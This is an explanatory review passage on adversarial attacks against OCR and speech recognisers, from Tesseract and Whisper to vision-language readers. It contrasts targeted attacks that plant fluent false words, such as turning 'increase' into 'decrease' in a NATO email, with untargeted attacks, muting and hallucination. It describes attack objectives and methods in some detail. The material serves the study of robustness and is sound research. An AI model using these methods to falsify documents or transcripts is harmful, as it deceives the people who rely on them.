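# Adversarial inputs that produce readable but false text, compared with random misrecognition

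## Background: two ways a machine can misread

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts images of text into digital text, and automatic speech recognition converts recordings of speech into text. Both use a recogniser, a trained model that takes in pixels or sound and outputs a string of characters. Every recogniser makes mistakes, many of them accidents caused by blur, background noise or an unfamiliar accent. An attacker can also cause mistakes on purpose, by computing a change to the image or recording that is too slight to mislead a person but makes the model output the wrong text. Researchers call the change an adversarial perturbation and the altered input an adversarial example. Machine translation, whose input and output are both text, is open to attacks of the same kind.

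If a perturbation to a clean image of the printed word "hire" makes an OCR program output "hxrqe", any reader will notice the error and a spell-checker will flag it. An output of "fire" is harder to catch. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, produced this error in Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR program, with a change to the image that left "hire" legible to a person. "Fire" is an ordinary English verb that also fits the grammar of a sentence about what a manager plans to do with an applicant, so someone has to check the image to find the mistake.

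### How a recogniser produces text

Lines of print and audio recordings don't mark where one letter ends and the next begins. Older OCR programs cut each line into single characters and classified each one, which worked badly whenever a cut fell in the wrong place. Current systems take a whole line or utterance as input and output the full string, and most do so in one of two ways.

The older way is connectionist temporal classification, or CTC. A CTC recogniser divides the input into a row of narrow positions, at least as many as there are letters, and gives each position a probability for every character in the alphabet plus a special "blank". Tesseract's network produces one set of 111 probabilities for every three pixels of width. Pick one symbol at each position and the result is an alignment. To turn an alignment into text, the program merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the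 blanks. With six positions and the choices c, a, a, blank, t, t, the two a's merge, the two t's merge, the blank disappears, and what remains is "cat". (A genuine double letter, as in "book", needs a blank between the two o's to survive the merging.)

Many alignments give the same word. With six positions, 84 of them collapse to "cat". The probability of a text t given an input x is therefore a sum:

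p(t | x) = Σₐ Πᵢ p(aᵢ | x)

Here a runs over all the alignments that collapse to t, and i runs over the positions. Training adjusts the model to raise this total for the correct text. After training, the program searches for the text with the highest total, usually by keeping a shortlist of the best candidates at each position.

Each factor in the product depends only on the input, so the letter chosen at one position does not affect the probabilities at the next. Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, trace CTC's main limitation to this independence, since it keeps the model from learning which word sequences are likely. Engineers often add a separate language model to compensate. In the results that Huynh and colleagues collect, one CTC speech recogniser had a word error rate (wrong, missing and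 extra words as a share of the correct transcript) of 27.3% on Wall Street Journal recordings without any linguistic information, and 8.2% with a model of three-word sequences attached. The independence is less complete than the formula suggests, because the network computes the probabilities from a wide stretch of the input and can pick up some spelling regularities from it.

A generative recogniser works differently. It writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and feeds each token back in before it produces the next. For an output y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

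p(y | x) = Πₖ p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

Every factor now depends on the preceding text as well as the input. Translation systems use the same next-token term, and Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) base their attack on it in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. They search for a change to the source sentence that makes the correct next word improbable, given that all the previous words are correct.

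The two designs can share nearly everything else. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which presents speech recognisers for more than 1,600 languages, puts either a single CTC layer or a generative decoder on top of the same kind of speech encoder. Both designs are in current use. The *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), which listed 86 speech models in March 2026, covers CTC decoders, two kinds of generative decoder, and transducers, which step through the audio as CTC does but also use the text they have already produced.

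Generative OCR systems are mostly vision-language models, which join an image encoder to a language model. Their knowledge of likely text helps when the print is faint but does harm when the page holds something unlikely. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tested one such model, DeepSeek-OCR, on a clearly printed sentence with absurd words swapped in, and the model turned "Squeaker" into "Square" and "rebound" into "rebroadcast". *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the same reliance on linguistic context can become a liability on damaged historical pages, and that benchmarks of clean modern documents will partly hide this problem. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) points out that filling a gap where the print is illegible and overriding legible print because it is improbable are separate failures.

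It is harder to say how much of this comes from the decoder. *PP-OCRv6* (2026) describes a compact recogniser that is not autoregressive, meaning it does not condition each token on the last, and shows it copying deliberate misspellings that four large vision-language models corrected. The recogniser's developers picked those examples, so they show that the effect exists but are weak evidence of how common it is. Better evidence comes from *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), in which Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues altered characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic text and found that all five of their vision-language models strayed further from the displayed text than either of two traditional recognisers did. This is only a tendency, since the program that turned "hire" into "fire" was a CTC recogniser, which is also not autoregressive, and on real scans Karamolegkou and colleagues saw the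 vision-language models break down into repetition and stray markup, which the traditional systems did not do.

### What the attacker asks for

An adversarial perturbation has to be small, and researchers make "small" precise by choosing a measure of distance D between the original input x and the altered input x', together with a limit ε:

D(x, x') ≤ ε

For images, D might be the sum of the squared differences between pixels, or the largest change to any single pixel. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attack DeepSeek-OCR. They use the largest change and set the main limit at 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. This limit approximates what people notice, and Sun and colleagues concede that it does not replace a study with human viewers.

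The proxy fails for written input because any changed word or letter is visible. Counting edits does not help much either, so the distance between texts has to measure meaning. Michel and colleagues point out that "he's very friendly" is one word away from "he's very adversarial", and a translation system that renders the two differently has made no mistake.

Write f for the recogniser and t for the correct text. An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way:

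f(x') ≠ t

A targeted attack fixes some other text t' in advance and succeeds only if the output is that text:

f(x') = t'

The distance limit applies to both targeted and untargeted attacks. During training, the loss measures how far the model's prediction is from the right answer; for CTC it is −log p(t | x). An untargeted attacker changes the input to raise the loss on the true text, while a targeted attacker changes it to lower the loss on a chosen text. With the image of "hire", the outputs "hxrqe", "hine", "fire" and an empty string all satisfy the untargeted goal, but only "fire" satisfies an attacker who chose that word. Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, but not the reverse, which is why Sun and colleagues call the targeted goal strictly stronger. On a full page, one lost comma would be enough to make the output wrong, so Sun and colleagues count an untargeted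 success only when the output has almost nothing in common with the original transcript.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box setting, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the loss. In a black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's official vocabulary for the field, adds a "gray-box" range in between. White-box access is a strong assumption, and researchers make it mainly to test how a system holds up in the worst case. Song and Shmatikov could make it because anyone can download Tesseract's parameters. Sun and colleagues used only the returned text, without confidence scores, which is roughly what a customer of a commercial OCR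 service would have.

### Chosen or unchosen, readable or garbled

An attack is targeted if the attacker chose the output in advance, whether or not that output is meaningful. Targeted and untargeted attacks can each produce either meaningful text or gibberish. These distinctions are easy to confuse, and Song and Shmatikov somewhat encourage the confusion when they explain that they chose targeted attacks because they expected, reasonably, that an untargeted one may well produce characters that form no valid text.

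| | Readable but false | Garbled or empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody chose the text** | "hire" comes out as "fire" | A film review comes out as broken English full of negative words |
| **Nobody chose the text** | "dinosaur" comes out as "diamond sword" | A page comes out as one passage repeated over and over |

An attacker might produce text that reads badly when the target is another program rather than a human reader. Song and Shmatikov altered the image of a favourable film review so that a program for rating opinions would score it as hostile. The OCR output didn't have to convince a person, so they could ignore grammar. Tesseract read "a whole lot of fun" as "a whole lot of junk", and "the best of the Swashbucklers" as "too mess too the Swashbucklers". The review's positive score fell from 0.91 to 0.07. A reader can still make out parts of the text, so it is only partly "meaningless".

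The repeated passage comes from an untargeted attack by Sun and colleagues. The attack made the output loop, which lengthened the transcript of one page from 7,775 to 27,411 characters.

Speech recognisers can produce fluent false text without an attacker, which complicates the distinction between adversarial and random errors. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two recognisers on ordinary and degraded recordings. When one speaker talked about birds that "still look like a dinosaur", the transcript read "other things about her that look like a diamond sword". This is usually called hallucination, meaning fluent output with no basis in the input, whether or not anyone attacked the system. Sayed and colleagues treat it as one result of a wider failure, in which the audio no longer constrains the transcript enough. The same failure can also produce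 garble, silence or repetition, as when a sentence about "large areas further north" was transcribed with "further" repeated dozens of times.

Fluent fabrications were rare in their data. From about 10,000 recordings, they selected transcripts that, with few exceptions, shared no run of four words with what the speaker said, and had a language model judge them under a strict definition. It classed one of 185 such transcripts from a CTC recogniser as a fluent fabrication, and eight of 116 from a transducer. The transducer's higher rate is what one would expect if conditioning on earlier output encourages fluent errors. But the two models were trained separately on partly different data, the filter missed some fabrications, and nine cases are too few to establish the cause.

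Other conditions produce far more. Whisper, OpenAI's generative speech recogniser, will transcribe recordings that contain no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites earlier work in which one version returned text for 40.3% of such inputs, often subtitle phrases or repeated acknowledgments. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes these sounds as "accidental" adversarial examples, an apt term because they have the same effect as an adversarial perturbation, though nobody computed them. Deliberate attacks can also produce readable but false text. Sun and colleagues list plausible substitutions among the failures in their trial runs, although no run produced the text the attackers wanted.

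Random misrecognition is wrong output whose content nobody chose, usually gibberish, dropped words or scattered substitutions. A meaning-changing output is well-formed and plausible but materially different from the source. "Diamond sword" is a random misrecognition because nobody chose its content, and it is also meaning-changing because of its effect on a reader.

### When a misreading changes the meaning

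An output counts as meaning-changing only if a person still reads or hears the source correctly, the output is well-formed, and it differs from the source on something that matters.

The first condition comes from Michel and colleagues, who propose that an adversarial example should preserve the meaning of the input and destroy the meaning of the output. If the attacker alters the image of "hire" so heavily that people also see "fire", a recogniser that outputs "fire" is correct. Their proposal does not supply the second condition, because gibberish destroys meaning as thoroughly as a false statement does. The bottom grade on their six-level scale for human judges covers both a sentence with a completely different meaning and a sentence with none. Judging whether a reader would be deceived requires separating the two.

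The third condition rules out harmless errors. One of the recognisers that Sayed and colleagues tested produced "fellow wrestlers also pay tribute to luna" where the speaker had said "paid". The sentence is well-formed but wrong, and for most purposes the error does not matter. By contrast, Huynh and colleagues illustrate the danger with a scenario in which a patient asks for medical help and added noise turns the transcript into a statement that all is well. Whether an error is harmless depends on how the transcript is used, since the tense of a verb could decide a point in a witness statement.

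*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) tries to distinguish hallucination from other transcription errors for speech in general. It classes invented content and significant changes of meaning as hallucination, puts similar-sounding substitutions, grammatical slips and repetitive noises in a separate group, and counts a reworded sentence with the same meaning as no error. The scheme is sensible, but its categories overlap for the errors an attacker would most like to cause. Hearing "fire" for "hire", for example, is both a similar-sounding substitution and a significant change of meaning.

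The two kinds of misreading roughly match an older distinction in security engineering between integrity and availability. Integrity fails when a system delivers false content, such as "fire" for "hire". Availability fails when it delivers no usable content, such as a page reduced to one looping passage. Sun and colleagues use the terms in much this way, describing targeted rewriting as an integrity attack whose likely targets are contracts, invoices and identity documents. They do not count an empty output as a success, so that nobody mistakes a blank result for tampering.

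In the official definitions, Vassilev and colleagues reserve availability for attacks that disrupt people's timely and reliable access to a system. They classify all evasion attacks, which alter the input to a finished model, under integrity, whether or not the output is readable. Under that scheme, a page of gibberish that arrives on time is an integrity violation if the attacker wanted gibberish. A long loop might still count under availability, which includes attacks that run up computing costs. Dividing errors by content is more helpful to whoever has to use the text, because a clerk can retype a page that came out as gibberish but has no reason to retype one that came out as good English. The official scheme also leaves out inaccuracy that no attacker caused, so "diamond sword" falls under neither heading, although the transcript is just as false.

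## Perturbations that aim only at error, and what comes out

An untargeted attacker looks for the altered input x' that gives the highest loss on the correct text t inside the distance limit:

maximise −log p(t | x'), subject to D(x, x') ≤ ε

The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Starting from the clean input, the attacker computes how a small change to each pixel or sound sample would affect the loss, then shifts each one slightly in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change exceeds the limit, the attacker moves the input back to the nearest allowed point. The attacker typically repeats these steps for a few dozen rounds.

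This formula measures only the probability of the correct text. Suppose an attack on the image of "hire" pushes the probability of "hire" from 0.98 down to 0.01. That probability moves to other strings, and the formula gives the same loss whether most of it goes to "fire" or to "hxrqe". Of the 456,976 four-letter strings, only a few thousand are English words, so a recogniser that spread the probability evenly would output gibberish after nearly every successful attack. Trained recognisers spread it very unevenly, in ways that depend on their design and training data.

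Some attacks compute their noise without using any text. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) describes one against language models that accept speech. The noise is designed only to move the model's internal representation of the audio as far as possible from that of the clean recording. The researchers use the correct transcript only afterwards, to count the errors.

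### Houdini: broken strings and word-like nonsense

The loss is only a stand-in for what an attacker of this kind wants, which is a high word error rate (WER). WER is a count, so it changes in jumps and has no gradient to follow. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, got around this by multiplying the count by something smooth:

P[g(x', t) − g(x', ŷ) < γ] · ℓ(ŷ, t)

Here g is the model's score for a text, ŷ is a wrong text, ℓ is the WER of ŷ against t, and γ is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The first factor rises smoothly as the model's score shifts from the correct text to the wrong one, and the second weights it by the number of wrong words. In the untargeted speech experiments, ŷ was "Forty Two" for every recording. It only gave the attack a direction, and the recogniser did not have to output it. Readability makes no difference here either, since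 "sinkt" and "sank" each count as one wrong word.

Cisse and colleagues attacked a CTC speech recogniser that had a WER of 12% on clean audiobook recordings. At the smallest distortion they tried, an attack using the ordinary CTC loss raised the WER to 20%, and one using the Houdini loss raised it to 2.3 times that. About 100 listeners compared 100 altered recordings with the originals and could tell them apart only 53.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

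For one clean recording, the model wrote "a great saint saint francis zaviour", with a single misspelling. After the attack, it wrote "i great sinkt shink t frimsuss avir". Only "i" and "great" are English words, and nobody would take the line for a real sentence. Most of the rest resembles the sounds it replaced, so *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* would class these errors as mainly phonetic. This kind of damage seems to have been typical. With the ordinary CTC loss at the largest distortion, 68% of words were wrong but only 9.3% of characters, so most of the wrong words must have been off by a letter or two.

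The researchers then took recordings they had altered to cause errors in their own model and played them to an Android phone running Google Voice, whose parameters they could not see. In one recording, the speaker says "Her bearing was graceful and animated she led her son by the hand". Google Voice transcribed the clean version almost correctly, but its transcript of the altered version began "Mary was grateful then admitted she let her son before the walks" and ended "slice furnace filter count six". In a second altered recording, the speaker makes a statement about a man reciting a poem, and the transcript had "I'm just not sure that you heard" in the middle.

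All of these are dictionary words. The passages make no sense as a whole, but parts of them are grammatical, false statements that nobody chose: Mary was grateful and admitted something, and a speaker isn't sure what somebody heard. The difference is probably because speech services of that period usually combined an acoustic model with a pronunciation dictionary and a language model, which restrict the output to real words in plausible order. This is a guess about a closed system from two published examples, but it fits the rest of the evidence, in which the same kind of perturbation produced different kinds of error in different recognisers.

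### Semantic Gambit: a language model without a chosen meaning

Houdini needs the whole recording in advance. An attacker disrupting the transcription of live speech cannot know what the speaker will say next, and once the disturbing noise starts to play, it also interferes with the attacker's own access to the clean speech. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) try to make up for the missing information with a language model, in an attack they call Semantic Gambit.

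The attacker listens to the first one to four seconds of speech. The target recogniser transcribes this opening, and the language model Llama 3 8B predicts up to 15 of the tokens that follow. A small generator network takes the opening's sound features, its transcript and the predicted continuation, and outputs three seconds of noise to lay over the speech that follows. During training, Xie and colleagues adjust the generator to raise the CTC loss on the correct transcript.

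The generator takes the predicted text as an input, but the training never favours a transcript that contains that text, or any sentence at all. The goal is the same as in PGD, and the attack does not plant a meaning, although its name and language model could suggest that it does. Xie and colleagues measure success by WER and figures derived from it, so a broken string and a false sentence of the same length can get the same score.

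The noise must stay at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, so the speech in the affected window carries 100 times as much energy as the noise. The main target was Wav2Vec 2.0 Large, a CTC recogniser with a WER of about 2% on unperturbed audiobook recordings. The table gives the WER, in percent, after a one-second opening, for three delays between the end of the opening and the start of the noise.

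| | No delay | 0.5 s delay | 1.0 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Semantic Gambit | 35.63 | 16.26 | 18.89 |
| Same generator without any text | 15.15 | 19.57 | 14.52 |
| Earlier sound-only attack, rebuilt | 12.23 | 8.28 | 5.34 |
| One fixed noise for every recording | 17.37 | 14.91 | 17.21 |
| Recogniser's transcript of the coming speech instead of a forecast | 23.53 | 16.00 | 21.42 |
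| PGD with the whole recording | 17.01 | 15.64 | 14.58 |

White noise of the same length and loudness left the WER within 0.2% of its value on clean audio. The errors therefore come almost entirely from the computed shape of the perturbation rather than from masking of the speech.

The headline rise from 2.05% to 35.63% assumes that the noise starts the instant the opening ends. On the researchers' hardware, the pipeline took between 0.56 and 0.73 seconds, and the language model's forecast accounted for nearly all of that time. In the one-second column, the one this hardware can meet, Semantic Gambit reached 18.89%, only slightly above the 17.21% from a fixed noise that ignores the speech. A faster language model could recover some of the drop from 35.63%.

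With no delay, replacing the forecast with the true continuation, taken from the recogniser's own transcript, gave worse results at every length of opening. This is odd, because the transcript should help more than the forecast if the forecast helps by identifying which words to disrupt. Xie and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from having a text channel and does not require an accurate forecast. The PGD figures are also lower than expected for an attack that has access to everything in advance, and are probably a poor guide to the best possible attack.

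Noise made for Wav2Vec 2.0 also worked on HuBERT, another CTC recogniser, with a WER of up to 19%. It hardly affected Whisper, which is generative. Whisper-small's WER was 4.10% to 4.90% under the attack and about 4% without it, and the median recording had no errors in the three seconds covered by the noise. Three variants of the attack, including the fixed noise, were no more effective. Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to override a damaged stretch of audio, and that noise built for CTC models has little effect on Whisper because its input format is different.

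*There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) found that Whisper resists random noise but not perturbations computed with access to its parameters. Untargeted attacks of that kind made every size of the model mistranscribe a large majority of inputs.

### A perturbation inside the voice

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, convert the speech into the internal features of a speech encoder, a network trained to represent how speech sounds, and alter those features slightly instead of adding noise to the recording. A vocoder, a network that turns features back into sound, then produces a new recording of the same sentence. The optimisation lowers Whisper-small's probability of the correct transcript, and a second loss term penalises jittery features and excess high frequencies. This attack is therefore also untargeted, but it limits the change to the features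 rather than to the waveform.

The attack raised Whisper-small's WER from 4.75% to 75.43%. Ten volunteers who transcribed the altered recordings by hand had a WER of 5.47%. When they heard the altered and original clips in pairs, they judged 86% of the altered clips indistinguishable from the originals. Few attack papers include a transcription test, but it matters here because an output counts as meaning-changing only if a person still hears the source correctly, as these volunteers did. When Liao and colleagues removed the attack term and kept the conversion to features and back, the WER was only 6.6%, so the resynthesis itself does little harm.

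The recordings also affected recognisers that were not used to make them. WER reached 52.96% on Whisper-large and, among CTC recognisers, 39.80% on a HuBERT model and 42.12% on a Wav2Vec 2.0 model. Perturbations can evidently transfer from generative to CTC recognisers. The failure Xie and colleagues saw may reflect a limit of noise made from CTC models more than a general barrier to transfer. In a small test with a loudspeaker and smartphones, 100 altered utterances gave a WER of 78.23%, against 7.45% for clean ones played the same way.

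A WER of 75% is a poor guide to what a reader would see. An empty transcript scores 100% because every word is missing. A fluent sentence unrelated to the source scores about the same if its length is similar, and a transcript that keeps repeating the same words can score several hundred percent.

### How the decoder shapes the error

In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) attacked both designs with the same aim, which makes theirs the most useful comparison. They computed untargeted perturbations on publicly available recognisers and applied them to private versions given further training in Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The noise had at most about one five-hundredth of the speech's energy. The attack raised average WER from 16.4% to 92.6%. A defence that includes such perturbations in the further training reduced it to 27.8%.

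The CTC models mostly produced damaged fragments. For example, the three-word Polish phrase for "the harvests were plentiful" came out as "z biory ble o bfte". None of these five pieces matches a word in the original, so the WER for the phrase is five errors over three words, or 167%. Whisper's errors looked very different. When a speaker said in Portuguese that the train reached the station ten minutes late, Whisper produced "Legendas pela comunidade Amara.org. Obrigado por assistir." ("Subtitles by the Amara.org community. Thanks for watching."). Nafez and colleagues point out that such a transcript shows no surface sign of an error. In other cases, Whisper repeated a phrase over and over.

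The two designs account for most of this. A CTC recogniser predicts each letter independently of the others, so a disturbance changes scattered letters, and no later step makes the results form words. Its output also cannot be longer than the number of positions, so it cannot loop endlessly.

A generative recogniser also conditions each token on the text so far. If a perturbation makes the audio uninformative, the decoder relies mostly on that text and behaves much like a language model continuing its own output. It may write a passage that was common in its training data. It may fall into a loop, because a phrase that has already appeared twice is more likely to appear a third time and the audio no longer provides evidence against it. Or it may produce the end marker early and write nothing. The attacker does not choose which of these happens, and the objective does not favour any of them.

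Experiments without an attacker give similar results, but the type of error varies between recognisers. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of each recording with silence, in scattered chunks, and classified the words that nine recognisers inserted. Whisper-small inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in loops. For a Wav2Vec 2.0 model with no language model, loops made up less than 2% of the inserted words, and the largest group was phonetic garble.

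Hallucination varies widely among recognisers that use a full-scale language model as their decoder. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B inserted only 1,353 words, 3% of them in loops, while loops made up 49% and 57% of the insertions from two Granite models. Ginjala and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly each system compresses the audio before the decoder receives it. On this account, a generative decoder makes loops and fluent inventions possible, and how often they occur depends on how much of the sound reaches the decoder. The models also differ in their training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of compression.

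Even with Whisper, only a minority of inserted words were readable inventions. On clean recordings of speakers with Indian accents, 43% of the words Whisper-large-v3 inserted were part of repetitive loops, 48% were grammatical filler, and 9.3% were fabricated content. It transcribed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens".

### Silence as an output

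Whisper stops transcribing when it outputs its end marker, so an attacker can produce an empty transcript by making that marker the first token. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, trained a single 0.64-second sound to do this. When added to the start of recordings, the sound produced empty transcripts for more than 97% of speech samples.

This is a targeted attack under the definitions used so far, and its chosen text is the empty string. It belongs in this section because it removes content without replacing it. It is much easier than planting a sentence because the attacker has to control only one token.

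Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, repeated the experiment on two of the smallest Whisper models and found that a sound with a quarter of the recommended maximum amplitude still worked. In their final comparison, it emptied 93.3% of transcripts on one model and 94.3% on the other. They also tried a looser attack that makes the end marker likely anywhere within the first few tokens, so the transcript may break off early. Its results are hard to rely on because, for the same model, it emptied no transcripts in one comparison and 97.9% in another, and the optimisation did not converge on the larger model.

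A transcript that stops early could be readable but false. For example, "the patient can go home if the scan is clear" would still be grammatical if it ended after "home", but it would mean something different. In the run where Wong and Shen report no empty transcripts for the smaller model, the remaining text was under 2% of the normal length, which is too short to mislead anyone in this way.

Muting is also fragile. A sound that Wong and Shen trained on one model size emptied no transcripts on the other. In tests by Liao and colleagues, muting gave a WER of 99.52% on the unprotected Whisper-small, the highest of any attack. On versions trained with adversarial examples, the WER under muting was only about 6%, close to the rate for clean audio. The attack developed by Liao and colleagues still caused a WER of around 70% on those versions.

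### What Whisper writes when nobody is speaking

The Amara.org subtitle line did not come from the perturbation. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* also reports it, in English and with no attacker involved. That study is the source of the 40.3% rate at which Whisper writes text when nobody speaks, measured with Whisper-large-v3 on 301,317 clips of noises, animals, machines and silence. "Thank you" made up almost a quarter of those texts, "thanks for watching" another tenth, and "subtitles by the amara org community" 0.46%. The paper attributes such phrases to training on video subtitles, which often run over footage without speech.

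Of the 41,231 different fabricated outputs, the 1,270 that occurred more than once made up 67% of the total. About 9% of the outputs involved loops. The sound had little influence on the wording. When the researchers cut or extended the same clips to different lengths, Whisper usually produced different text. Length also affected how often Whisper produced any text, from 52.1% of one-second clips to 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of thirty-second clips.

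The type of disturbance affected the type of error. The researchers took 80 speech recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added either silence or other sounds before or after the speech. With added sounds, 80.3% of the hallucinations they detected involved loops. With added silence, 34.1% involved loops and about two thirds contained stock phrases. An attacker who could control these conditions might influence whether a failure is visible or readable, though none of the attacks above is designed to do so.

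*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* shows that the problem persists with Whisper's own filter for non-speech switched on. Whisper-large-v3 still returned text for 44.25% of clips in one collection of environmental sounds and 76.08% in another, while the small model did so for 23.50% and 12.33%. One reason the filter misses so much may be that the decoder that writes the text also supplies the estimate of whether anyone is speaking. (The remedy in that paper, which edits the decoder's internal activations, cuts the rate sharply.)

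### Where "random" stops meaning "unreadable"

When a CTC recogniser has no language model, an attack that aims only at error mostly produces text that looks wrong, as people usually assume. The Houdini transcript and the Polish fragments are both examples. The exceptions are mostly short words, where changing one letter can happen to produce another real word, as when "a" became "i" in the Houdini example. The assumption is less reliable when the recogniser has a dictionary and a language model. Google Voice's output was nonsense overall, but a reader who saw only one clause of it might have believed that clause.

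This assumption fails for generative recognisers. The same untargeted objective can produce a loop, an empty page or fluent but false text, and the attacker does not control which one appears or need to know. Vision-language models that read print have the same generative design. Sun and colleagues provoked a loop in DeepSeek-OCR, which suggests that these models share at least some of the behaviour. It is still unclear how often untargeted attacks produce readable but false text, because WER, the main measure in these attack studies, does not distinguish between the outcomes.

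"Random" is also an imprecise description of what Whisper writes. Nobody chooses the content, but two phrases account for about 35% of its output on non-speech audio. Stock phrases like these are easier to catch than their fluency suggests, because "thanks for watching" is out of place in a medical record or a train announcement. When a speaker's mention of sea monkeys was transcribed as "go and see what happens", the error was harder to catch because that sentence would fit almost any conversation.

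## Replacing printed words with their opposites

An attack that aims only to cause errors produces a believable false sentence by luck, if at all. To produce one reliably, an attacker has to choose the false text first and then compute an image that the recogniser will convert to that text. Song and Shmatikov did this to Tesseract in 2018. As far as they knew, nobody had yet published adversarial images against a model that outputs a string of characters. Earlier work on images had mostly attacked classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list.

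### Pulling the image towards a chosen word

Song and Shmatikov look for the altered image x' that minimises

c · [−log p(t' | x')] + ‖x' − x‖²

The first term is the CTC loss on the attacker's text t', which falls towards zero as the recogniser gives t' a higher probability. p(t' | x') is the sum of the probabilities of all alignments that collapse to t', so the attacker doesn't have to decide which columns of pixels should hold which letter.

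The second term is the squared distance from the clean image, summed over all the pixels. Squaring penalises large changes disproportionately. Changing one pixel by 0.4 adds 0.16 to the term, while changing four pixels by 0.1 each adds only 0.04, so the formula favours faint changes over a dark blot. This penalty replaces a fixed limit ε.

The constant c weights the recognition loss against the squared distance between the altered and clean images. For single words, Song and Shmatikov set it to 20. If the image of "hire" starts with a 1% probability of being read as "fire" and ends with 90%, the loss on "fire" falls from 4.6 to 0.1, which lowers the weighted loss by 90. Their altered images lay at a distance of about 3 from the clean ones, which adds about 9 when squared. This increase is much smaller than the drop in weighted loss, so the optimisation will add the noise.

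The recogniser has to return t' exactly. To get "fire", the attacker must change the first letter and leave the other three alone, which is hard because Tesseract's network uses the neighbouring letters to read each one. In Song and Shmatikov's example, a perturbation that turns "include" into "exclude" by changing the first two letters may fail to turn "internally" into "externally" when applied to the same two letters. The attacker must therefore compute a new perturbation for each word, and again for each new document that contains the word.

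### Finding a false word that fits

Song and Shmatikov took their replacements from WordNet, a dictionary database that links words to their opposites. They allowed at most two single-letter edits between paired words of up to five letters, three for six to nine letters, and four for longer words. "Hire" and "fire" are one edit apart, "glad" and "sad" two, and "superiority" and "inferiority" three. The rule keeps the perturbation small but excludes many everyday opposites. "Good" and "bad" are three edits apart, as are "hot" and "cold", which is one too many for such short words. Many of the remaining pairs differ only at the front, like "ascend" and "descend".

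The replacement must also be the same part of speech as the original, so that the sentence stays grammatical, but a grammatical sentence can still make no sense. Song and Shmatikov give the example of "They carelessly fired the barn", which becomes "They carelessly hired the barn". "Hire" is the opposite of "fire" only when "fire" means to dismiss an employee, and here it means to set alight.

Song and Shmatikov suggest that an attacker could score the new sentence with a language model and abandon the replacement if the score is very low. "Hired the barn" should score badly because the phrase is rare in English. This check works on one sentence at a time, so it can miss a conflict with the rest of the document. For example, "I am sad that" is a normal way to begin a sentence, but it looks strange in an otherwise congratulatory letter. For whole documents, they suggest asking crowd workers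 whether the text makes sense. They report no measurements for either check, so it is unknown how many of their replacements would have passed.

### How often Tesseract returned the opposite

The word experiment used 120 pairs of antonyms in 16 fonts: Arial, Courier, Georgia and Times New Roman, each in regular, bold, italic and bold italic. Tesseract read between 96.67% and 100% of the clean images correctly, depending on the font. On the altered images, it returned the chosen antonym for 79.17% of the words in regular Courier and for 96.67% in the three best fonts. The rate was 90% or higher in 14 of the 16 fonts.

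These rates are high, given that only an exact match with the target word counted as a success. However, the setting favoured the attackers, who had the model's parameters and had picked word pairs that already looked alike. In regular Courier, the attack missed the target for 25 of the 120 words. Tesseract rejected none of the images, so in these cases it must have returned either the correct word, which is harmless, or some third string, which is a random misrecognition. The paper does not separate these two outcomes, and it does not include a test with human readers. The published images are easy to read, with the changes visible as slight smudging around the letters.

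### Two words in an email about NATO

To attack a whole page, Song and Shmatikov render the text as a clean image, find the lines that contain a word on their list, and compute a new image for each of those lines. They leave the other lines untouched, and Tesseract reads them as before.

Words from the paper's list occur in 2,207 of 7,945 published Hillary Clinton emails, or about 28%, with an average of 3.05 such words per email (presumably counting only emails that have at least one). These figures count opportunities for the attack, not successes. Some of the replacements would make no sense in context, like "hired the barn", and the paper demonstrates the attack on only two emails.

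One of them is a statement welcoming President Obama's decision to send more troops to Afghanistan. In the source, Obama has decided to "substantially increase the numbers of US forces", and the writer expects the other NATO allies to follow "as the US increases its commitment". In Tesseract's output, Obama has decided to "substantially decrease" the numbers, and the allies will act as the US "decreases" its commitment. The attack changed two letters in each of two words, which gives a word error rate of 1.2% for the 161-word statement.

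Song and Shmatikov describe the result as the exact opposite of the original, which is a little too strong. The attack left a third "increase" unchanged, in the passage about the allies' own contribution, so in the output the US cuts its forces while the allies "also" make a substantial increase, and the "also" no longer refers to anything. The output still presents what is now a troop reduction as proof of the president's resolve. A careful reader could notice the problem in either passage, and anyone who remembered the announcement would know the text was wrong. But each sentence is grammatical, and the false version describes a policy that a government might well have adopted.

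### Dates, names and amounts

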